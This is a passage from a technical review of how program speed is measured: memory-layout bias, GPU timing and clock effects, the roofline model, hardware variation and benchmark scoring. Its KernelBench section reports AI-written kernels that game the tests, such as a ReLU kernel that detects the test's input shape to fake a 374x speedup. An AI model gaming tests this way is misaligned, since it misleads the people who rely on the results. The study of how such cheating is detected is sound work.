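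They first changed the size of the environment variables, which are pieces of text, such as the user's name, that a Unix system passes to every program it starts. This text sits in memory before the program's stack, where the program keeps its local variables. Adding text to a variable that the program never reads therefore shifts the stack and changes how the local variables line up with the cache and other parts of the processor. For perlbench, one of the 12 programs, the measured benefit of -O3 ranged from 0.91 to 1.07 depending on the amount of text. For lbm it ranged from 0.88 to 1.09, so -O3 could look like a 12% slowdown or a 9% speedup.

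They also changed the link order, the order in which the linker joins the compiled files into one program, which changes where the code sits in memory. Across 33 link orders for perlbench, the measured speedup from -O3 ranged from 0.92 (a slowdown) to 1.10. For five of the 12 programs, -O3 appeared to help with some link orders and hurt with others. Repeating the runs did not expose the problem, because each setup gave nearly the same result every time.

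These are the extreme cases. For the median program, the gap between the best and worst link orders was 0.02 on the same Core 2 processor, but 0.08 on an older Pentium 4. Biases of this size matter because many claimed improvements are small too. Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed 133 papers from four conferences, 88 of which had a section on experimental evaluation. The median speedup in those 88 papers was 10%, and none dealt adequately with measurement bias. Most used several benchmark programs, but this does not necessarily cancel out the bias. When Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged the benefit of -O3 over their own 12 programs, the average still varied by 7% across 66 memory layouts.

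One way to find the source of a bias is to control the suspected cause and see whether the bias changes. Mytkowicz and colleagues forced the stack to start at the same address regardless of how much text the environment contained. The benefit of -O3 then no longer varied with the amount of text, except in perlbench, which copies the environment into another part of its memory.

Another approach is to vary the setup deliberately, so that the bias becomes noise and averages out. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 setups. They measured a speedup from -O3 of 1.007 ± 0.003, a real gain of less than 1%. However, this method only removes bias from factors the experimenter thinks to vary.

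### Moving the program while it runs

In *STABILIZER*, Curtsinger and Berger change a program's memory layout during each run. They argue that an ordinary compiled program is a single sample from its possible layouts, however often someone runs it. Shuffling the link order doesn't fully solve this because it moves whole files, so making one function longer still shifts every later function in the same file.

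Their tool, Stabilizer, places each part of the program at random:

- **Code.** When the program starts, Stabilizer puts a breakpoint, an instruction that interrupts the program, at the beginning of every function. The first call to a function triggers the breakpoint. Stabilizer then copies the function to a random address and replaces the breakpoint with a jump to the copy. At regular intervals it puts the breakpoints back, so the next call moves the function again.
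- **Stack.** Each function call stores its local variables at a random address instead of directly after those of the previous call. Stabilizer changes these addresses at regular intervals as well.
- **Heap.** This is the memory that a program requests as it goes along. Stabilizer keeps a shuffled stock of free blocks and hands them out at random. It cannot move a block that is already in use, so it works best for programs that request many small blocks and soon release them.

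The total running time is then a sum over many random layouts, so by the central limit theorem it approximately follows a normal distribution, and standard statistical tests can be used. Curtsinger and Berger consider about 30 layouts enough for this approximation. The published version, *STABILIZER* (2013), reports a median overhead of less than 7%.

Curtsinger and Berger used the tool to test the optimisation settings of LLVM, another widely used compiler, on SPEC CPU2006. Moving from -O1 to -O2 made a significant difference, but they could not distinguish the effect of -O3 over -O2 from random noise. In a draft from November 2012, they reported that 12 of 18 programs changed speed significantly under -O3 when tested one at a time, and that four of those 12 became slower. A test across the whole suite gave a p-value of 0.291, which means that if -O3 had no effect, chance alone would produce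 a difference at least this large 29% of the time. The individual tests suggest that -O3 changes the speed of many programs, but not consistently for the better, so the suite-wide result does not prove that it has no effect.

Chen and Revels object that methods like Stabilizer work only for particular languages or systems, and often require changes that ordinary users cannot make. Stabilizer also randomises only memory layout, so a hot processor or a slow disk can still bias the result.

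### What GPUs add

A program on the main processor puts a kernel in the GPU's queue and carries on without waiting for it to finish. A timer that stops as soon as the kernel is queued measures only how long it took to submit the work, so a slow kernel can look as fast as a quick one. *StarSD* (2026), which presents a faster way for language models to generate text, avoids this by having the GPU record when the work starts and ends, and by waiting until all kernels have finished before reading those times.

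Waiting for a GPU to finish can also distort timings. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programs written in three languages, reports that the operating system took about 130 microseconds to wake the main program after the GPU had finished. The delay affected some versions more than others, and one occasionally seemed to run four times slower than normal, although its kernel took no longer. Timing several kernel launches together and dividing by their number fixed this. However, one kernel filled a table with entries, and launching it again on the same table would have measured only lookup speed, so each launch needed fresh data.

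Data left over from earlier runs can also make later runs faster. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) describes an experiment that timed a GPU reading matrices of many sizes, one size after another. The read time drifted by 43% over each sequence because the GPU had kept recent data and memory addresses in its caches. On a plot of time against size, this warm-up would have looked like an effect of size. The paper's remedy is to test the sizes in random order.

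The opposite mistake is to time a kernel by itself when it will normally run among others. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) compares matrix-multiplication kernels at two memory speeds. The kernels ran 8% faster at the higher speed when timed alone. But when thousands ran back to back, as in real use, the average kernel took 12.4% longer at that speed, probably because of occasional stalls in the memory system.

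GPUs also change their clock frequency with temperature and power use. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports typical variation of 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. *What Irregularity Costs* records a much larger change, from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz within one session. If an experimenter timed all of program A's runs before program B's in such a session, B could look much faster only because of the clock. Alternating the two programs, and changing which goes first, spreads the drift over both. A rising clock also weakens the case for using the minimum time, since the shortest run may be the one with the highest frequency.

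Many experimenters therefore lock the clock, but the locked frequency can introduce a bias. Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for examining kernels, locks the clock by default. On a GB200, a recent Nvidia GPU, *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) found that the lock held the clock at 1.094 GHz instead of 2.062 GHz, and that kernels took 1.82 to 1.84 times as long as in normal use. A single correction factor cannot fix this, because a faster clock speeds up a kernel less when the kernel spends its time waiting for memory. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* instead recommends running a heavy load for about a second and a half and locking the clock at the median frequency the GPU reaches. Even then, the chip may overheat and slow down. The procedure in *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) checks for this after every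 five measurements and, if it has happened, discards those five and waits ten seconds for the chip to cool.

### How much GPUs and cloud machines vary

In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) measured more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in working data centres. Running times for identical matrix multiplications varied by 1.64% to 14.04% across thousands of GPUs of the same model, depending on the hardware and where it was installed. When they ran the same kernels 1,000 times on a single typical GPU, the times varied by only 0.98% to 6.46%. Much of this variation came from changes in clock frequency, and heat limits caused 76% of those changes. An experimenter who repeats a test on one GPU can therefore miss most of the variation between GPUs.

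Differences between chips matter even more when many GPUs work together, because each step of a training run has to wait for the slowest GPU. In a run on more than 64,000 GPUs, Golden and colleagues found a median step time of 19.3 seconds, but 5% of the steps took 21.6 seconds or longer. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes the same problem inside single machines with several GPUs, where the hotter ones run slower and hold back the cooler ones. Managing power and heat better improved performance by up to 6%.

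On rented cloud machines, the experimenter does not usually choose the physical hardware. Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025), in *TUNA*, tested more than 43,000 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure over 480 days. They report the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean:

| Component | Variation |
|---|---|
| Processor | under 1% |
| Disk | under 1% |
| Memory | 4.92% |
| Cache | 8.82% |
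| Operating-system tasks | 14.39% |

A program that mostly does arithmetic may therefore give steady timings on a machine where a database does not. These figures exclude the cheaper "burstable" machines, which run fast until they use up an allowance. One database's performance on those machines fell by more than half when the disk-use allowance ran out.

Repeated timings can hide differences between machines. Some cloud services run a customer's function on whatever machine is available, and these machines can have different processors. *Same Function, Different CPU* (2026) points out that consecutive calls may all go to the same machine, so the timings agree but describe only one kind of processor. Sending many calls at once makes the service use more machines, but many of the timings then include the function's startup time. According to *Towards an Optimized Benchmarking Platform for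 CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), the usual remedy is to repeat the benchmark on different virtual machines.

Noise is a bigger problem when someone uses timings to choose among many versions of a program, as automatic optimisers do. Suppose an optimiser times 20 equally fast versions once each, and the timings have a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the version it picks will look about 5.6% faster than it is, because that version had the luckiest timing. A fresh timing of the chosen version removes this error.

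Freischuetz and colleagues measured how much noise slows an optimiser that searches for good database settings. With 5% noise, the optimiser needed 100 attempts to reach the performance it reached in 40 without noise. Some settings also performed well on one machine and badly on others. In the worst case, 63.3% of the settings the optimiser chose as best lost at least 30% of their performance on new machines. The researchers' system, TUNA, tests promising settings on additional machines before accepting them. For one of Microsoft's production workloads, the settings TUNA chose had 46.8% lower latency on average than those chosen by testing on a single machine.

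## Why hardware changes which program is faster

Even a timing free of noise and bias shows only which of two programs is faster on the machine tested, and the order can reverse on another machine. Every program needs both arithmetic and data from memory, and machines supply the two in different proportions, so a machine can suit one program and slow down the other.

### The roofline model

A processor cannot do arithmetic faster than its peak rate. It also cannot fetch data faster than its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between the memory and the chip. Each limit sets a minimum running time, and the program takes at least the longer of the two:

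running time ≥ max(FLOP / peak FLOP/s, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

This is the roofline model, which *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) proposed for programs on multicore processors. Only bytes that travel to or from main memory count, so data that the processor finds in its cache is excluded. Taking the longer time instead of the sum assumes that the processor can compute and transfer data at the same time, an assumption that *The Configuration Wall* (2025) makes explicit. Without any overlap, the total would be the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the bound.

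A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte it moves. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls a machine's peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth the machine balance. The paper's example is a CPU that performs 1 trillion FLOP/s and moves 50 GB/s, so its balance is 20 FLOP per byte. On this CPU, a program with an intensity below 20 is memory-bound, meaning the CPU's arithmetic units spend part of the run waiting for data. A program with an intensity above 20 is compute-bound, and faster memory would not speed it up. The roofline model is named after its graph of attainable FLOP/s against intensity, which slopes upwards while memory is the limit and goes flat at the machine's peak, like one side of a roof.

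The intensity of a calculation can depend on its size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. If each number takes 2 bytes and each of the three matrices crosses between memory and chip once, the traffic is 6n² bytes and the intensity is n/3. That is about 1,365 FLOP per byte for n = 4,096, but only 43 for n = 128. On a machine with a balance of 100, the large multiplication is compute-bound and the small one is memory-bound. This helps explain why Bartoldson and colleagues found that time followed FLOP for large matrices but not for small ones.

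When several chips share the work, the rate at which they exchange data sets a third limit on speed. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) gives an example with a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s, a memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s and a bandwidth between chips of 0.5 TB/s. One operation requires 2 trillion FLOP, performs 10 FLOP per byte of memory traffic and exchanges 1 TB between chips. The arithmetic takes 0.2 seconds and the memory traffic 0.1, but the exchange takes 2 seconds.

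### A worked reversal

Machine A performs up to 100 trillion FLOP/s and moves 1 TB/s. Machine B performs only 50 trillion FLOP/s but moves 2 TB/s. Programs P and Q do the same task. P needs 1 trillion FLOP and moves 5 GB, while Q needs 0.4 trillion FLOP and moves 15 GB. If both programs reach the roofline bound, their times are:

| Program and machine | Arithmetic | Memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
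| P on A | 10 ms | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Q on A | 4 ms | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| P on B | 20 ms | 2.5 ms | 20 ms |
| Q on B | 8 ms | 7.5 ms | 8 ms |

P is faster on A, and Q is faster on B. With P as the baseline, Q's speedup is 0.67x on A and 2.5x on B. The order would still reverse if the arithmetic and memory times added up instead of overlapping perfectly. On A, P would take 15 ms and Q 19 ms; on B, P would take 22.5 ms and Q 15.5 ms.

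In the roofline model, changing the hardware can reverse which of two programs is faster only if one needs fewer FLOP and the other moves fewer bytes. A program that needed less of both would have shorter minimum times for computation and data movement on every machine. Programmers often reduce one by increasing the other, for instance by storing a result to avoid computing it again.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs show how much the balance can differ between similar chips. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, list the same peak for both, 67 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers. But their H100s move 2.41 TB/s and their H200s move 4.89 TB/s, so the balances are about 28 and 14 FLOP per byte. An operation with an intensity of 20 FLOP per byte is therefore memory-bound on the H100 and compute-bound on the H200. According to *KernelSight-LM*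 (2026), shifts like this are one reason performance is hard to predict from one GPU generation to the next.

### Why FLOP and parameter counts predict time badly

A FLOP count ignores memory traffic, so it would rank Q ahead of P on both machines. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) reports a real case of the same mistake. A stencil computation updates each point of a grid from its neighbours. The paper timed versions written with different programming tools on one GPU, an Intel Arc B580. Multiplying the reported rates by the times for the main kernel gives these totals for three of the versions:

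| Version | FLOP (billion) | Data moved (GB) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTC | 14.5 | 7.8 | 20.3 |
| Triton | 12.6 | 9.3 | 23.7 |
| SYCL | 16.6 | 8.2 | 26.1 |

The GPU's balance is about 34 FLOP per byte, and all three versions have intensities of about 2 or less, so they are heavily memory-bound. The Triton version did the least arithmetic, but the TinyTC version moved the least data and finished first. The SYCL version moved less data than the Triton version but took longer, because it reached only 78% of the peak bandwidth, compared with Triton's 97%. The roofline gives only a minimum time, and programs can take longer for reasons such as inefficient kernels or imperfect parallelism.

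Parallelism also separates programs with equal FLOP counts. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, on 64 of Google's TPU v3 AI chips. One network had 48 narrow layers and another had 12 wide ones. They needed almost the same computation per image, 4.43 and 4.44 billion FLOP, but the deep network took 0.64 ms and the wide one 0.35 ms. Each layer has to wait for the previous one to finish, while the chip can do much of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel. (The deep network was also more accurate, at 61.8% against 58.3%, so the comparison does not make the wide one better overall.)

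Parameter counts can be even more misleading. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and apply the same parameters to each patch. Dehghani and colleagues timed one such network with two patch sizes:

| Patch size | Parameters (million) | FLOP per image (billion) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with larger patches has 10% more parameters but is 65 times faster, because it has far fewer patches to process. The FLOP count reflects this speedup much better, falling by a factor of 84. Dehghani and colleagues observe that most measures of efficiency agree when the networks are variants of one design, though the deep and wide networks are an exception. Comparisons between different designs are less reliable. For example, EfficientNets, another family of image networks, were optimised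 for FLOP count. They were among the most accurate networks at a given FLOP count, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed on an Nvidia V100 GPU.

### Overhead from software

Most neural networks run on a framework, such as PyTorch, that turns a description of the network into kernels for the GPU. In PyTorch's default mode, the CPU submits each operation separately while the GPU works through the earlier ones. The running time is then roughly

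max(number of kernels × CPU time to launch one, total GPU time of the kernels)

If the kernels are short, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives, and the time taken to launch them determines the running time. *The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) showed that the running time can then stay almost the same when the FLOP increases about fourfold. In its tests of BERT-Base, a 12-layer language model, on an Nvidia RTX 8000 GPU, one input of 128 tokens took 13.6 ms. Four such inputs together took 13.4 ms, and so did a single input four times as long. Doubling the width of the layers, which roughly quadruples the FLOP, also gave 13.4 ms.

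Reducing FLOP does not help in such cases, and it can slow the program down if it adds kernels. The Funnel Transformer shortens its input as it passes through the layers, so it uses 42% fewer multiply-and-add operations than BERT at comparable accuracy. It trains 33% faster, but each shortening step adds operations for the CPU to launch, and the trained model was slower than BERT at processing new inputs, even in larger batches.

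A faster GPU may not reduce latency. BERT took longer to process a single input on an A100 than on a V100, although the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high. When kernel launches are the bottleneck, latency depends on the rest of the system, including the CPU.

Other software can reduce the overhead. TorchScript and ONNX Runtime compile the network before running it and merge some of its operations. With 16-bit numbers and one input at a time, TorchScript was on average 34% faster than default PyTorch, and ONNX Runtime was 71% faster. With more than 16 inputs in a batch, the choice of software made little difference.

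Fernandez and colleagues expected overhead to become more important as GPUs improved. In their tests, the GPU's own speed limited BERT on an old GTX 1080 Ti, but launch overhead limited it on the newer RTX 3090. They used PyTorch 1.12.1, released in 2022, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Fixed delays still matter, though, because the 130-microsecond wake-up delay that *What Irregularity Costs* reported in 2026 is about twice as long as a 4,096-row matrix multiplication would take at the peak rate of Nvidia's B300.

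### Numerical precision and power limits

Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory traffic and, on chips with suitable circuits, raises the peak FLOP/s. How much time this saves depends on the bottleneck. Fernandez and colleagues saw the expected speedup on large batches but none on small ones, where the framework's overhead determined the latency. A program that relies on 16-bit arithmetic may therefore be faster than a competing program on one machine and slower on another that lacks the circuits for it.

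Computing centres often cap the power each GPU may draw, and a cap can slow arithmetic more than memory. Ujeniya and colleagues tested H100s and H200s with caps from 200 to 700 watts. At 200 watts, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth but multiplied matrices much more slowly than at 400 watts. A tight cap therefore lowers the H100's machine balance. In the earlier example, a cap that reduced machine A's peak from 100 to 60 trillion FLOP/s without affecting its memory would raise P's time to 16.7 ms. Q would still take 15 ms, so Q would now be faster on A as well.

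Power caps can also change which machine is faster. On a memory-bound test, the H200's memory drew up to about 220 watts, compared with 125 for the H100's, so a tight cap leaves less power for arithmetic on the H200. When Ujeniya and colleagues ran a vision transformer on one GPU of each type, the H100 was faster at low caps, the two were about equal at 400 watts, and the H200 was faster at high caps.

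Operators can save energy by capping GPU power. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, tested 320 H100s on a Swiss cluster. Lowering the cap from 700 to 450 watts per GPU made a standard linear-algebra benchmark 11% slower but reduced its energy use by about 20%. Reproducing a timing therefore requires knowing the power cap as well as the GPU model.

### Machines that should be identical

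Golden and colleagues found that GPUs of the same model can differ in speed, and other studies show that the size of the difference depends on the program. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 90% of the GPUs in each of five large clusters. Matrix-multiplication times varied by 7–9% within a cluster, excluding outliers that took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. On one of the clusters, times varied by 22% for training ResNet-50 but only 1% for PageRank, a memory-bound program that scores the points in a network.

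Compute-bound programs vary more because they tend to push a GPU to its power limit. Chips differ slightly in manufacture, so some have to lower their clock frequency more than others to stay within the limit. Memory-bound programs often use less power, so the clock can stay high. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ClusterBench*, found the same contrast on newer hardware. Matrix-multiplication speed varied by less than 5% across 304 A100s over several months, while a memory-bound test on 160 A100s varied by less than 0.05%. The 5% figure covers only the middle 90% of the results, a narrower range than Sinha and colleagues used, so it does not show that GPUs have become more uniform since 2022.

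Which of two programs is faster can differ between two GPUs of the same model, because the variation in speed between the GPUs depends on the program. Suppose a compute-bound program takes 96 ms on a typical GPU and a memory-bound one takes 100 ms. On a GPU where only compute-bound work takes longer, by 8%, the first program takes about 104 ms and the second, still at 100 ms, is faster.

*PAL* (2024) reports that slow GPUs stay slow, and that temperature and cooling explain only part of the difference in speed. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that in the five clusters Sinha and colleagues studied, a user who asked for four GPUs would get a slower one between 22% and 50% of the time, depending on the cluster.

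Some machines are slow because they are faulty. Richart and colleagues ran their benchmark 40 times on each node (a computer with four GPUs) without letting the GPUs cool down between runs. Several nodes slowed down sharply after two or three runs, so one short test per node would have missed the problem. The vendor found that the thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chips, were defective, and the nodes recovered once it had replaced them.

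The machine that does the timing can also affect the result. To test a server, experimenters usually have other machines send requests and time the replies. *Taming Performance Variability caused by Client-Side Hardware Configuration* (Antoniou, Volos and Sazeides, 2024) reports tests of this kind on Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory for quick access. The measured latency was 80–150% higher when the timing machines used their default power-saving settings than when they used high-performance settings. Memcached needs only about 10 microseconds for a request, but a sleeping processor can take up to 200 microseconds to wake up and record the reply.

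The timing machines' settings also changed how much a server improvement appeared to help. Antoniou and colleagues let each server core run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. The measured 99th-percentile latency, which 99% of requests do not exceed, improved by at most 3% when the timing machines used power-saving settings and by as much as 13% when they used high-performance settings. For a slower image-search service, the measured speedup was similar under both settings, because the wake-up delay was small compared with the service's own latency. Antoniou and colleagues also surveyed 20 recent papers, and only two described the timing machines' hardware settings.

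### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers test ideas on the chips they have and tend to drop the ideas that run slowly. Engineers then write software and design chips for the ideas that survive, which gives those ideas a further advantage. Hooker's main example is deep neural networks, which became practical decades after their invention, when researchers began running them on GPUs designed for video games.

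There is good evidence that some algorithms that need less arithmetic run inefficiently on current hardware. In Bartoldson and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, splitting up the large matrices cut the FLOP count but slowed the network down. Dehghani and colleagues attribute such slowdowns on GPUs to the standard libraries, which work best on one large multiplication. Setting many of a network's weights to zero and skipping them can also reduce FLOP greatly, but the time falls by much less, because GPUs process scattered numbers less efficiently than complete matrices.

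However, poor support does not always decide the result. FNet is a language model that replaces attention, the step in which a transformer compares the words in its input, with a Fourier transform. When Fernandez and colleagues tested it, neither TorchScript nor ONNX Runtime supported the Fourier transform, so FNet had to run in default PyTorch. It was still 10% faster on single inputs than BERT running in ONNX Runtime. (This compares only speed, not accuracy.)

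Better software can also remove a program's disadvantage without new hardware. Programs usually pad shorter sentences so that they can process sentences of different lengths in one batch. Skipping the padding saves arithmetic, but the GPU then has to handle inputs of irregular length. Fernandez and colleagues used PyTorch functions written for such inputs. In batches of 128, latency was 81% lower than with a method that launched the whole network at once but also processed the padding.

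Hooker's historical claim, that good ideas have lost out because they did not suit the hardware, is much harder to test. A fair test would compare two algorithms after engineers had put equal effort into chips and software for both. The timing experiments use existing chips, so they can show that an algorithm is at a disadvantage but not how well it would do without that disadvantage. Someone who needs to run a program this year should still choose whatever is fastest on the machines available, but for someone choosing which algorithms to research over the next decade, a slow result on today's GPUs is weak evidence against an idea.

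### Fixing the machine, testing several or counting operations

The simplest remedy is to run both programs on the same machine, as some training-speed contests require. This measures real time without hardware differences, but the result may not hold on other machines. If people keep competing on one machine, they will also favour programs tuned to it. When the programs are close in speed, both should run on the same physical GPU, not just the same model, with the same power cap and software versions.

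Testing on several machines can reveal reversals, but it takes more work and may not produce a single winner. Averaging the speedups would produce one, but could mislead. Q's speedups of 0.67x on A and 2.5x on B have a geometric mean of 1.29x, which might lead someone who owns machine A to choose Q even though Q is slower on that machine. The average also depends on which machines the experimenter includes. With three machines like A and one like B, it would be 0.93x, and P would appear faster.

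Counting operations avoids the choice of machine. It works well for studying how an algorithm's work grows with its input, but it gives up the direct connection to time. Reporting the bytes moved and the number of kernels as well would let readers estimate the running time on their own machines. These estimates have limits too. The number of bytes depends on the size of the cache, and programs differ in how close they come to the roofline. In the stencil example, the roofline bound is 20.3 ms for the SYCL version and 23.0 ms for the Triton version, but the Triton version was faster. (Dividing the bound by the measured time gives a score for how well a program uses its machine, but a program with a worse score can still finish sooner.)

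Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting FLOP, parameters and speed together. They accept that nobody can time a program on every kind of hardware, so they advise researchers to limit efficiency claims to the setup they tested. Fernandez and colleagues add that researchers should name the framework as well as the hardware, since a model developed in default PyTorch may later run in different software.

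## How workload, baseline and scoring rule change the result

Even on one machine, with noise and bias under control, a program's speedup depends on the inputs, the baseline program and, when there are many tests, the rule that combines their results into one score. Benchmarks for AI systems that write fast code give good evidence of how much these choices matter, because researchers have scored the same AI-written programs under different rules.

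### Input size and input values

Suppose a program takes 0.1 ms to look up a record by searching through a list. A new version first spends 5 ms building an index, then takes 0.01 ms per lookup.

| Lookups | Old version | New version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 ms | 5.1 ms | 0.2x |
| 100 | 10 ms | 6 ms | 1.7x |
| 10,000 | 1,000 ms | 105 ms | 9.5x |

The new version breaks even at about 56 lookups, and its speedup approaches 10x as lookups increase. An experimenter could truthfully report either a fivefold slowdown or an almost tenfold speedup. The useful figure is the one for the number of lookups users actually make. If that number varies a lot, a table like this one is more informative than any single speedup.

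The values of the inputs matter as well as their number. KernelBench gives a language model 250 PyTorch programs and asks it to write GPU kernels to replace them. Its standard tests fill the inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. One of the problems is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so on these tests the correct output is identical to the input. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe a ReLU kernel by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that checks whether the input has the exact dimensions of the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. Its measured speedup was 374x, but it gives wrong answers for negative numbers.

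Tailoring a program to its inputs is sometimes legitimate. Another GPT-5.5 kernel contains a loop that runs at most 64 times, because the problem's data has 64 channels. This fixed limit lets the compiler produce faster code, and the kernel was 2.2x as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of specialisation because GPU programmers routinely write kernels for known sizes, but they reject kernels that rely on particular input values.

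In *PERFOPT-Bench*, which presents a benchmark for AI agents that optimise C programs, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) think the boundary varies from case to case. Specialising a program for one workload can be sound engineering if the company will never run any other. Benchmark instructions therefore need to specify which inputs the program has to handle. The instructions for GSO, a benchmark described below, tell agents not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in the test script (Epoch AI, *GSO*).

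### A baseline that is too slow

A baseline that takes twice as long as it should doubles every speedup. KernelBench's PyTorch baseline was slower than it needed to be because one setting was off. That setting sends 32-bit matrix multiplications through Tensor Cores, circuits in recent Nvidia GPUs that multiply small matrices much faster than the ordinary cores do. It uses a format called TF32, which keeps fewer digits of each number. A kernel that turned TF32 on and called Nvidia's standard library could therefore look much faster than PyTorch, although a PyTorch user could get the same benefit by changing one line.

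Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline by turning TF32 on. They also added hidden tests, which run each kernel on the standard inputs and on three copies with every number multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1. A kernel must pass all four tests to be counted as correct. In May 2026 they tested seven language models on an H200 GPU. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without being able to run them, and only the fastest correct one counted.

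GPT-5.5 did best, but its average speedup fell from 1.43x under the original rules to 0.88x under the corrected ones. None of the seven models beat PyTorch on average. The cause of the fall depended on the type of problem:

| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Original rules | After first correction | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37x | 1.17x (hidden tests) | 0.90x |
| Chains of operations | 1.67x | 0.88x (TF32) | 0.85x |

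Many of the chains include a matrix multiplication, which TF32 speeds up. Single operations such as ReLU gain nothing from TF32 but are easier to fake. Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems on which a correction had a large effect for at least one model. An effect counted as large if the TF32 correction cut a speedup by half or more, or if a kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The TF32 correction alone affected 21.2% of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%.

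Although the average speedup was below 1x, GPT-5.5 still beat the corrected baseline on 53% of problems, and some of the gains were real. One of its kernels computes GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, 8.5x as fast as PyTorch. PyTorch launches seven kernels for this calculation, each reading from and writing to memory, while GPT-5.5's version does everything in one pass. The calculation involves no matrix multiplication, so the TF32 setting doesn't affect it.

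Zhang and colleagues also had two language models inspect 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after both corrections. Both models flagged the same six, four of which were judged to be cheats after manual review. The number of incorrect kernels is probably higher, because one model flagged eight others for faulty algebra that happened to give nearly correct answers on the hidden tests. The paper doesn't give the number of kernels that looked faster before the corrections, so it doesn't show what share of the claimed gains survived.

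The corrected baseline runs in PyTorch's default mode, which is not its fastest. Zhang and colleagues expect that PyTorch's compiler, which merges operations, would widen the gap on the more complex problems. On the other hand, the models could not time their kernels and improve them. They also did better in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the faster Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x against that baseline on chains of operations.

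Changing the number format can turn a speedup into a slowdown. GPT-5.5 merged a matrix multiplication and the several smaller steps that follow it into one kernel, which ran 1.70x as fast as PyTorch in BF16 but only 0.21x as fast in 32-bit arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the multiplication taking half as long in BF16, which makes the time saved on the smaller steps a larger share of the total. That would explain a smaller gain in 32-bit arithmetic, but not why the kernel took almost five times as long as PyTorch. They estimate that the smaller steps took only 0.15 ms of PyTorch's 0.95 ms. The slowdown would be consistent with the matrix multiplication running without TF32, though the paper does not test this.

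### Using the hardware's limit as the target

Comparing a kernel's running time with the fastest time the hardware allows makes the result depend less on who wrote the baseline. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) makes this comparison for 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models, using Nvidia's B200 GPU. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", the paper's name for the hardware limit.

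The score uses three times:

- Ts is the calculated limit, the shortest time in which the GPU could do the work according to the roofline model.
- Tb is the time of the baseline program.
- Tk is the measured time of the new kernel.

A correct kernel's score is

S = (Tb − Ts) / ((Tk − Ts) + (Tb − Ts))

and an incorrect kernel scores zero. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 100 and the kernel takes 75. The score is 50 / (25 + 50) = 0.67. A kernel that only matched the baseline would score 0.5, one that reached the limit would score 1, and one that took 200 microseconds would score 0.25. If the limit were 10 microseconds instead of 50, the 75-microsecond kernel would score only 0.58. Its speedup would be 1.33x either way, but it would have more room left for improvement.

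The score still depends on the baseline. If a better baseline took 80 microseconds, the same kernel's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.55. Lin and colleagues keep their baseline programs private and may replace them with faster ones, so scores from different releases are not directly comparable. They produced the current baselines with AI agents, whose kernels had a median score of 0.732 when PyTorch was the baseline. Now that these kernels are the baseline, each scores 0.5 by definition.

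The timing protocol runs each kernel 10 times to warm up and then times 50 runs, using start and end times that the GPU records. It does this three times and takes the mean. Before every timed run, it clears the GPU's L2 cache by writing zeros to 256 MB of memory and copies the inputs to new addresses so that the kernel cannot reuse anything from the previous run. The clock stays locked at 1,500 MHz, each submission runs in its own process, and only one benchmark runs on a GPU at a time. These rules make the timings more repeatable, but clearing the cache is also a choice of workload. When a kernel runs inside an AI model, the previous kernel may have just produced its inputs, so some of them could still be in the cache.

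Lin and colleagues compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit, defined as Tk/Ts. On logarithmic scales the correlation was only 0.10, and a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit. The reason is that the two quantities are linked by the starting point. If Tr is PyTorch's time, then

(Tr/Tk) × (Tk/Ts) = Tr/Ts

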